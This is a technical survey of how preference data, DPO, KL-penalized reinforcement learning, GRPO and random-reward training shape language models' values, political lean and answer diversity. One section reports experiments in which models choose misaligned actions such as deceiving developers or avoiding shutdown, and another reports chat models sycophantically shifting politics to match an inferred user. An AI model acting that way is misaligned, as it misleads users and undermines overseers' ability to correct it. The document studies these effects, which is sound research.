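Researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of two preference datasets with each of two training methods, for eight runs in total. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback, which stresses truthfulness and following instructions, pushed both models towards being informative, while HH-RLHF pushed them towards kindness. But the models mostly did not converge. Qwen put more weight on information and less on appearances than Llama did with either dataset.

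The one exception was the researchers' estimate of the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project, which reinforcement learning brought to about the same value in all four of its runs. Those runs used the same reward model, which was built on Llama 3. Each run made only one pass through its data, so longer training might have brought the models closer together.

Preference data may leave such differences in place because the two answers in a pair rarely differ in values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. Preference training on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF then changed them much less, although support on climate change rose by as much as 27 percentage points. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took similar stances and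 differed in style. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite stances, direct preference optimization (DPO) did change the models' stances.

Ordinary preference data can still change a model's values. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo 3 7B rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. They could predict the changes during DPO fairly well from the dataset, without training on it.

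Even comparisons that do address a value may leave an earlier lean in place if they are evenly split. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently. Each copy was trained on a different mixture of the two parties' answers, and the resulting models ranged from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture brought every copy back to the middle, but DPO on a balanced mixture left them close to where the first round had left them.

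This can happen because DPO fits the comparisons with an implicit reward, β · log(π/π_ref), where π_ref is the model at the start of that stage. If the labels split evenly between two answers, the best fit gives both the same implicit reward, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in π_ref. A model that began by giving the Democratic answer nine times as often as the other would still do so. An even split therefore preserves the lean in DPO, although it can remove one from a separate reward model, as it did in the example with tone.

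### Political lean

An earlier finding about reward models may have a similar explanation. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of facts and three sizes of the Pythia language model. They removed the little political content they found in the datasets. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matched topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and the difference usually grew with model size.

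The lean varied by topic, with left-leaning statements scoring higher on climate, energy and labour unions, and right-leaning ones scoring higher on taxes. Fulay and colleagues tested whether style could explain the results by training a simple model that uses only short runs of words. That model showed a similar lean on only one of the four datasets, and the researchers did not determine the source.

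The base model, Pythia, is a plausible source of the left-leaning preference because the labels covered hardly any politics. Pythia may already have favoured left-leaning statements, or it may have represented them as similar to true ones, so that training on facts raised their scores too. Scoring the same statements with reward models built on other base models would help show whether Pythia is responsible, but Fulay and colleagues used only Pythia for this experiment.

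Later work gives some support to the idea that the political lean comes from pretraining. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found that the training data of open models contains more left-leaning than right-leaning text. The stances in the data correlated strongly with the models' own, and this correlation was already present in most base models. But Fulay and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which base models leaned further right than fine-tuned ones, so the lean is probably not simply inherited from the base model.

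"Left-leaning" may also be too simple a description. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public reward models with surveys of Americans and found that the models most closely matched people from the South with less formal education. Overall agreement with people varied between models, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst match was similar, with an average correlation of 0.67. This skew seems to be shared by reward models with different developers and base models.

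For chat models, the measured political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six chat models leaned left by default but moved well to the right when the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican.

### Changing what the base model reads

Comparing Llama with Gemma can't show which part of pretraining matters, because the two differ in data, architecture and much else. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed only the data, pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different text about AI. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The documents added to the pretraining data described AI systems in situations similar to some of these scenarios. The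 researchers left the other scenarios out of the documents to test whether the documents' effect would generalize.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

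All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. So the pretraining data still affected behaviour after identical later training. The direction of the effect is harder to predict, since the model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AI also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to target.

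In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to assign ships to trade routes, using data that fit two different motives. Before fine-tuning, one copy of GLM-4.5-Air was trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then fine-tuned on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximizing profit always meant choosing the same ship. When the two motives later conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

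The effect was fragile. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the opposite motive, charter-following in the first copy fell from 90% to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell from 92% to 46%. The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method. In a test with Gemma 4, reading about the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

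The subject of later training can also affect which values a model keeps. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers added compassion for animals to an 8-billion-parameter model. This compassion survived later training on coding but weakened during training on helpfulness.

Just 164 examples overrode 190 million tokens of documents, while 77,000 comparisons did not close the gap between Llama and Gemma. The likely reason is that each of the 164 examples set one motive directly against the other, whereas raters seldom have to choose between independence and relationships in ordinary preference data. If so, developers could correct a preference inherited from the base model with fairly few comparisons, but they would first have to know about it.

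## How reinforcement learning chooses among equally rewarded answers

A reward model's preferences affect users only through the policy trained on it. Reinforcement learning can turn a slight preference into an almost absolute one, and it can also produce a strong preference between two answers that receive exactly the same reward. The result depends largely on the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

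### What the KL penalty preserves

For one prompt, training maximizes the average of r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the answers y that the policy writes. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the formula for the best policy, which Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama. Define the distribution

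G(y) = π_ref(y) · e^[r(y)/β] / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ G)

The policy has no effect on the first term. The KL divergence is zero if π and G are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is G itself. Z cancels when we compare two answers:

π(y₁) / π(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · e^([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

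If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the two answers keep the odds they had in the reference policy. Changing β or swapping π and π_ref in the penalty doesn't affect these odds. The model's preference between the two answers therefore comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

The model can still become more repetitive. Suppose the reference policy, when asked to name a fruit, answers "apple" 45% of the time, "orange" 5%, and something that isn't a fruit 50%. Both fruits earn a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With a small β, training removes the wrong answers, and the model then says "apple" 90% of the time and "orange" 10%. The odds between the two fruits are still nine to one, but someone who saw only that "apple" had doubled might think raters preferred apples.

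A small gap in reward can greatly change how often the policy writes each answer. In the earlier example, raters who picked the longer answer in 60% of ties gave it a score advantage of 0.405. With β = 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^4.05, or about 58. If the reference policy wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy writes the longer one 98% of the time. It would reproduce the raters' 60–40 split only at β = 1.

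| β | Longer answer's share if the reference policy gave it 50% | Longer answer's share if the reference policy gave it 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

In the last column, the reference policy gives the shorter answer a higher probability, but the reward model gives the longer one a higher score. The two effects cancel at β = 0.405/ln 9, or about 0.18. A developer who lowers β past that point, perhaps to improve the model's accuracy, also switches the model's preference from the shorter answer to the longer one.

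*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference policy could produce. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, in which a model gives only one or a few answers where many would be equally good. The proof is correct, but the probability can be tiny. GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that with a commonly used β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another.

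### Sharpening towards typical answers

Raters' preference for familiar text combines with the KL penalty in a particular way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for typicality:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^[r_true(y)/β]

After training, the odds between two equally good answers are the reference policy's odds raised to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the reference policy splits 60–40 between two equally good jokes, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.1. The power is 5, so the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6, and the split becomes about 88–12. With no typicality bias (α = 0), the split would have stayed at 60–40.

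Zhang, Yu and colleagues call the bias a tie-breaker because it determines which answer the model favours when answers are equal in quality. It is a skew because it pushes towards answers the reference policy already favoured, and retraining with a new seed would not change that direction.

The size of the effect in long answers is less clear. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but their formula uses the total for the whole answer. If the bonus depends on the average, the power for an answer of n tokens is 1 + α/(βn). With the measured α of 0.57 and β = 0.1, the power is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only 1.03 for a 200-token answer.

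The bias can still matter for long answers, because typical and unusual answers can differ a lot in average log-probability. Raters gave 42–47% higher odds to an answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival. If a reward model learned exactly this advantage, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the answer's odds against its rival by 33 to 47.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. A request for one joke therefore gets the same joke every time, but the most typical list covers a range of jokes, in roughly the proportions the model learned during pretraining.

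In a test with US states, 95% of the answers to a direct request were California, and nearly all the rest were Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with a probability for each, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text.

The researchers also tested creative writing on several models and scored how much the outputs differed in meaning, from 0 to 100.

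| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but more than half of each gain came from simply asking for five answers. When people rated diversity on a four-point scale, the probabilities accounted for most of the gain for poems and stories but very little of it for jokes.

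Verbalized sampling also works on a model that has lost most of its diversity. A 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4 for diversity on poems. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it scored 10.8 with direct requests and about 30 with verbalized sampling. The trained model could therefore still produce many of the alternatives. But verbalized sampling mainly undoes the sharpening by restoring the frequencies of pretraining text, which also favor some equally rewarded answers over others.

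### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty, especially for tasks with checkable answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that a language model trained only to maximize reward collapses. If one answer has the highest score, the best policy produces only that answer.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that when several answers share the highest score, a policy earns the same reward however it divides the probability among them. A policy that always gives the same correct answer earns as much as one that gives every correct answer equally often, so the training process determines the division.

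Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this process in a simple model where each outcome i has an adjustable number zᵢ and a probability pᵢ proportional to e^zᵢ. Let aᵢ be the outcome's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Exact gradient ascent changes zᵢ at the rate pᵢaᵢ, so for two outcomes

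d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

If the two outcomes have equal rewards, they have the same advantage a, and the right-hand side becomes a(p₁ − p₂). While the policy still produces worse outcomes, a is positive, so the likelier of the two becomes even more likely relative to the other. If every possible outcome ties, a is zero and nothing changes.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 20%, and a wrong answer 50%. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. Following the equation gives these results:

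| Wrong answers | Split between the two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60–40 |
| 10% | 69–31 |
| 1% | 83–17 |
| 0.1% | 93–7 |

As the policy improves, it produces one correct answer increasingly more often than the other, although both earn the same reward. Progress also slows, and once errors are rare, reducing them to a tenth of their current rate takes roughly ten times as long as all the training so far.

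Sinha and colleagues overstate the case when they describe collapse as inevitable even when rewards are equal. The exact gradient leaves a 60–40 split unchanged if there are no worse answers, and it keeps two equally rewarded answers equally likely if they start that way. A KL penalty also pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model.

### Sampling drift

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers rather than computing it exactly. Suppose there are only two answers, both earn a reward of 1, the policy gives the first 60% of the time, and the algorithm uses the raw reward without subtracting an average. Sampling the first answer raises its logit, z₁, by an amount proportional to 0.4, and sampling the second lowers z₁ by an amount proportional to 0.6. The average change is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, but each step still moves the policy. These steps form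 a random walk that slows near either extreme, so after enough training the policy will usually give one answer nearly all the time.

*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies near-ties in a continuous-time approximation of this kind of training. The learner repeatedly chooses among fixed options with noisy rewards, where two options are almost equally good and the rest are much worse. Unless the learning rate is very small, the learner effectively settles on one of the top two at random while it is learning to avoid the worse ones. Preventing this requires a learning rate on the order of the square of the gap between the top two, so halving the gap means cutting the learning rate to a quarter. In a near-tie, the second-best option yields only slightly less reward per choice.

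GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, reduces this drift. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer in the group is correct, all advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change.

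When a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, every correct answer gets the same positive push, so the version that happens to appear more often gets a larger total push. If the policy gives two correct versions equally often, a group with eight correct answers will contain more of one version than the other 73% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards also makes the push larger when errors are rare. With nine correct answers out of ten, it raises a correct answer's advantage from 0.1 to 0.33.

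An answer that becomes unlikely enough may never recover, because the policy writes it too rarely for training to reward it often. If GRPO samples 16 answers per prompt, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of groups.

### Would a rerun pick the same winner?

Lochab and colleagues trained a small artificial policy with GRPO and no KL penalty. Three of its possible outputs were correct. When one of the three started out more likely than the others, nearly all the probability ended up on it. This is a skew, because a rerun from the same starting point would tend to favor the same output. When all three started equally likely, the policy still collapsed onto a single output, but which one was arbitrary, so that result is noise.

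GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 3B for a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward if they were correctly formatted. They trained the model with a range of β values and several seeds. In all but one run, the model ended up giving only one answer. In most of those runs the answer was 1, which the base model already favoured.

Every run had a KL penalty, but the formula for the best policy does not fully explain these results. It predicts that 1 and 2 keep their original odds, so no run should have lost the other number unless the base model almost always said 1. The runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain with the formula. Feedback and sampling drift probably caused the collapse before the weak penalty could restore the odds. The base model then tilted the runs towards 1, and chance produced the exceptions.

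The number of ways to reach an outcome can also determine which of two equally rewarded outcomes a model learns to prefer. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO reached both goals early in training, but ended up going to the 35-path goal nearly 100% of the time. Retraining should give the same result, because the grid's layout favours that goal. Language models may similarly come to prefer an answer that has many more natural phrasings than another, though the experiment did not test this.

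### Making tied answers equally likely

To keep tied answers in use, a developer has to change the reward or the objective. When training uses a KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues give good answers a bonus that cancels the reference policy's preference among them. In the fruit example with β = 0.1, "orange" would get an extra 0.1 × ln 9 ≈ 0.22, and the best policy would say "apple" and "orange" equally often. In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with this bonus produced both numbers about equally often. The gains were smaller on creative questions, where a model trained with the bonus gave 4.1 to 4.6 distinct kinds of answer in ten attempts, compared with 4.0 after ordinary GRPO.

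Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by how often the outcome appears in the group, so that common outcomes lose their advantage. For two outcomes with equal rewards, the equation becomes

d/dt log(p₁/p₂) = −R · (p₁ − p₂)

where R is the sum of all outcomes' rewards. The likelier outcome now loses ground until the two are level. They tested the method on Gemma 3 4B with puzzles that have many valid solutions, such as three-dimensional structures that all look the same from above. Repeated sampling found 90% of the valid structures, compared with 32% after ordinary GRPO. On two other kinds of puzzle, the share rose from 16% to 44% and from 10% to 61%.

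This correction suits rewards of 0 and 1 better than scores from a reward model. When rewards differ, it makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward, so rewards of 1 and 0.5 lead to a 67–33 split. Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so adding 9 to both should change nothing, but it would make the split almost even. The method also has to count how often each outcome occurs, which is difficult for essays or conversations because they rarely repeat exactly.

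TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, proposed changing the update rule so that a fixed reward moves the policy only a fixed amount from its starting point. In their tests beyond the simplest setting, the policy did not collapse, but it was unclear what it would converge to.

Developers do not always want equal shares, either. *MaD-RL* (2026) describes rewards that train a policy to match any chosen distribution. One such reward is an answer's target probability divided by its current probability under the policy, minus 1. This is positive for answers that the policy gives too rarely. Someone has to choose the target distribution, so how to break ties becomes an explicit decision.

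If the goal is for a model's answers to vary as people's do, supervised fine-tuning may be enough. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models on answers to three large surveys. For three of the models before training, two answers from the same model were typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as likely to match as two answers from people. With enough examples, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some of the models started out more varied than people and became less so. This approach requires many human answers to the same kind of question, and later reinforcement learning could still make the model's answers less varied.

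### When one strategy crowds out the rest

Mode collapse among equally correct answers may matter even when users need only one of them, because a model that loses alternative ways of solving a problem may do worse when its preferred method fails. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) examined this in models trained on mathematics, science and coding.

The researchers define a strategy as a group of reasoning traces that training updates strengthen or weaken together. In practice, these groups largely matched recognizable solution methods. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two related algorithms concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. They also derive the minimum number of strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy across varied problems, and argue that training eventually leaves the model with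 fewer. In their experiments, accuracy often rose for a while and then dropped abruptly.

A fixed KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. Huang and colleagues prove that if the best strategy's reward exceeds the next one's by enough relative to β, the optimal policy uses the best strategy almost exclusively. This is the same exponential effect that turned a gap of 0.405 into odds of 58 to 1. The proof does not cover exact ties, but two strategies rarely succeed equally often.

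Mesh Learning gives the model four different solution methods to try on each training problem and penalizes uneven growth in their probabilities. Qwen3 4B trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, compared with 43.3% under the best of the usual methods. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, still scored 43.3% when the four solution methods were suggested without the balancing penalty. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is four more correct answers on average. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model solved about ten more problems at least once than it did with the usual methods, a gain of 32.6 percentage points.

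These results are good evidence that balancing strategies helps. They are weaker evidence that losing strategies causes the sudden drops in accuracy, because something else late in training could cause both the loss and the drops. The theorem on concentration doesn't predict which strategy will prevail, so researchers would have to repeat training from the same starting model to find out whether the choice is random or tends to favor particular strategies.

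## Training on random rewards

Researchers can test what training does without feedback by replacing the feedback with coin tosses. The model writes answers, each answer receives a reward of 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and training proceeds as usual. The rewards therefore carry no information about which answers are better. If many such runs change a model in the same direction, that direction must come from the starting model, the prompts or the training algorithm.

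Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are correct. Two training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys produce the same model, because nothing in the training depends on the key.

### How GRPO and clipping work

Researchers have mostly run this test with GRPO, which measures each answer's advantage, A, against the rest of its group. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

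If four coin tosses give rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1. Over many tosses, each answer's average advantage is zero, because swapping heads and tails reverses every sign. The tosses therefore don't favor correct answers on average, even when the model is usually right. As Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious Rewards*, most of the answers rewarded are then correct, and so are most of those penalized.

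Something similar can happen in ordinary training when a reward model gives equally good answers slightly different scores. If four such answers score 2.02, 2.00, 2.02 and 2.00, their advantages are 1, −1, 1 and −1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantages would be the same if two answers had been right and two wrong. However, a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, while a coin toss may not.

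GRPO often updates the model several times on one batch of answers, and clipping limits how far those updates go. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. For each token, the algorithm maximizes

min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearer end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the upward push on a rewarded token stops once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value. The downward push on a penalized token stops at 0.8 times the old value.

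### A 21-point gain from coin tosses

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized for mathematics, with five kinds of reward and no KL penalty. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
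| Heads in a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually led to similar gains, while rewarding none left the model unchanged.

The model also wrote code more often as it trained on random rewards. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. During training, the share of answers containing code eventually rose to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 percentage points to its overall accuracy, roughly half of the gain.

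A test without any training supports this explanation. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy rose by 15 points. The same opening cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

Random rewards mostly failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. One fine-tuned OLMo 2 model already wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right 21% of the time when it used code and 40% when it didn't. If random rewards strengthen a model's existing habits, they help only when those habits lead to correct answers.

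### Is clipping the cause?

Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping makes random rewards shift a model in a consistent direction. Once a token's probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, rewards no longer raise it, but penalties still lower it. Below 0.8 times the old value, penalties no longer lower it, but rewards still raise it. Clipping therefore tends to pull tokens back towards their old probabilities.

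Clipping affects tokens unevenly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. A token that started at 85% can't reach its upper limit of 102%, so clipping can only push it up. A token that started at 2% can reach its upper limit of 2.4%, so clipping can also hold it back. Tokens that were already likely therefore tend to become more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

When the researchers turned clipping off, neither accuracy nor the use of code rose reliably. But two of their three methods for turning it off also cut the number of updates to an eighth, which might explain the lack of reliable gains. The third method removed clipping from the formula directly. Training then became very unstable, though some runs still reached high accuracy.

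In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the tokens in their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

That ratio is weaker evidence than the runs themselves, because random changes that average zero largely cancel out over many updates, while even a small bias accumulates. If the random part of each update were 17 times as large as the bias, the accumulated bias would be about as large as the accumulated random part after 17² ≈ 290 independent updates.

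Clipping may still reduce the variety of a model's answers. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case. For a choice between two options, their formula for small unclipped updates predicts that a split more even than about 82–18 becomes more lopsided on average, while a more lopsided split tends to even out. Random rewards can therefore move a model from an even split toward one option, but chance determines which one.

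Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to the model's strength, because a model that is usually right writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. In their tests, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training without clipping broke down. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. But the average advantage of correct answers is zero however strong the model is, so this argument better explains strong models' smaller fluctuations than their improvement.

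### Or did the model remember the test?

The test questions may have been in Qwen's pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a newer test, it completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

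Wu and colleagues then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved its accuracy steadily, but random rewards did not. The researchers also found that the prompt format had made the untrained model look worse than it was, so part of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by tracing answer retrieval to particular layers of the network.

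Memorization of the test probably doesn't fully explain the gains, since the smaller Qwen model may also have been trained on the test but gained little. The Llama model that improved is not clear evidence against memorization, because Chen and colleagues note signs of the same contamination in its base model and in the model it was trained to imitate.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations still have something in common, since habits of writing code, remembered problems and mathematical strength are all properties of the starting model.

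### The same answers and the same coin tosses

Mao and colleagues tested the role of the starting model more directly. They used two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) published by the developers of OLMo 2 7B. One was saved at the end of pretraining and the other slightly later, after another 5 billion tokens. By then the model had entered mid-training, which uses more selective data, including school-style mathematics problems.

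Each checkpoint wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The researchers trained both checkpoints on both sets of answers, using identical coin tosses and no clipping. They did this 16 times with new answers and tosses, and tested each trained model on 200 other problems.

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy | Runs gaining over 10 points |
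|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% | 0 of 16 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% | 3 of 16 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% | 2 of 16 |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% | 6 of 16 |

Something about the two checkpoints themselves must have made them diverge. Both received the same answers and rewards, so the cause can't be a difference in how many mistakes were accidentally rewarded. Clipping can't explain the divergence either.

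The best runs make the overall gains look better than they were. When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's answers, nine of the 16 runs ended below the later checkpoint's starting accuracy. Without the run that reached 80%, the mean gain would have been only 0.4 points. When the later checkpoint trained on its own answers, 13 of 16 runs ended above its starting accuracy.

Only one of the six planned statistical tests remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In that test, both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's answers, and the later checkpoint's accuracy changed by an average of 13.6 points, up or down, compared with 1.8 for the earlier one. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a stronger response in the later checkpoint than of reliable improvement.

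The results also depend on how the researchers extract the models' answers for scoring. The models sometimes solved a problem and then invented another one, and the scoring program could take a number from the invented problem as the answer. A second program ignored everything after the start of a new question. With that program, the earlier checkpoint's score fell from 41.5% to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on whose answers it trained on, while the later one's rose from 14.5% to 38.4% or 39.3%. Mao and colleagues have not validated this second method. If it is right, the same answers and coin tosses made one checkpoint worse and the other better.

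A wider survey of OLMo 2 checkpoints, in which each model wrote its own answers throughout training, showed a similar pattern. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% accuracy or higher, while 15 of the 96 runs from mid-training checkpoints did. But the average change in accuracy varied between mid-training checkpoints, from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. All 15 high-scoring runs fell below 50% when the researchers required answers to be in the requested format.

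### Prompts made of random text

The prompts matter too. Mao and colleagues took an OLMo 2 checkpoint from the end of mid-training and trained it with random rewards on prompts containing random tokens. In one version, the tokens replaced the question, below an instruction to solve the math problem and show the reasoning. In the other, the prompt contained only random tokens. They ran each version 32 times, and the checkpoint's accuracy before training was 20.5%.

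| | With the mathematics instruction | Random tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final accuracy | 17.5% | 20.4% |
| Best final accuracy | 68.5% | 23.0% |
| Runs gaining over 10 points | 4 | 0 |
| Runs losing over 10 points | 12 | 0 |

The instruction made large changes possible, but more were losses than gains, and the average run got worse. Even with real mathematics problems, the mean fell to 14.0%, though the best run reached 78%. The two kinds of random prompt also differed slightly in which tokens they allowed, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the instruction's effect.

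The mathematics of GRPO helps explain why the model and the prompt both matter. Coin tosses can only strengthen or weaken answers that the model actually writes. Mao and colleagues show that, before the optimizer adjusts it, the update for a prompt has an average of zero and a covariance of

(1 − 2^(1−G)) / G · F

where G is the number of answers in a group. The Fisher information matrix F describes how changes to the weights would alter the probabilities of the model's own answers to that prompt. The model and the prompt therefore determine which directions the random steps mostly follow. The formula doesn't predict whether those steps will improve accuracy.

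### What a test of values would look like

These experiments measured skills, mostly in mathematics, with some tests on coding and looking up facts. A random disturbance may bring out a skill that a model already has but seldom uses. It doesn't follow that random rewards would shift a model's values in a consistent direction.

Most runs in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2 settled on the number the base model already favoured. This comes somewhat closer, although a preference for 1 over 2 is hardly a value.

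A more direct test could use a Llama and a Gemma model, since these families differ in how highly they rank words about freedom and love. Both models would write advice on questions such as whether to move abroad for work or stay near family. Researchers would then train each model on the same pool of answers, using the same coin tosses to assign rewards. They would repeat this with many seeds and measure how often each model's advice on new questions favoured independence.

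If individual runs scattered in both directions and the average stayed the same, random rewards would only add noise. If most Llama runs moved towards independence and most Gemma runs towards relationships, training would strengthen leanings that nobody had rewarded. If both models moved the same way, the likely causes would be the algorithm, the prompts, the shared answers or something the two models have in common.

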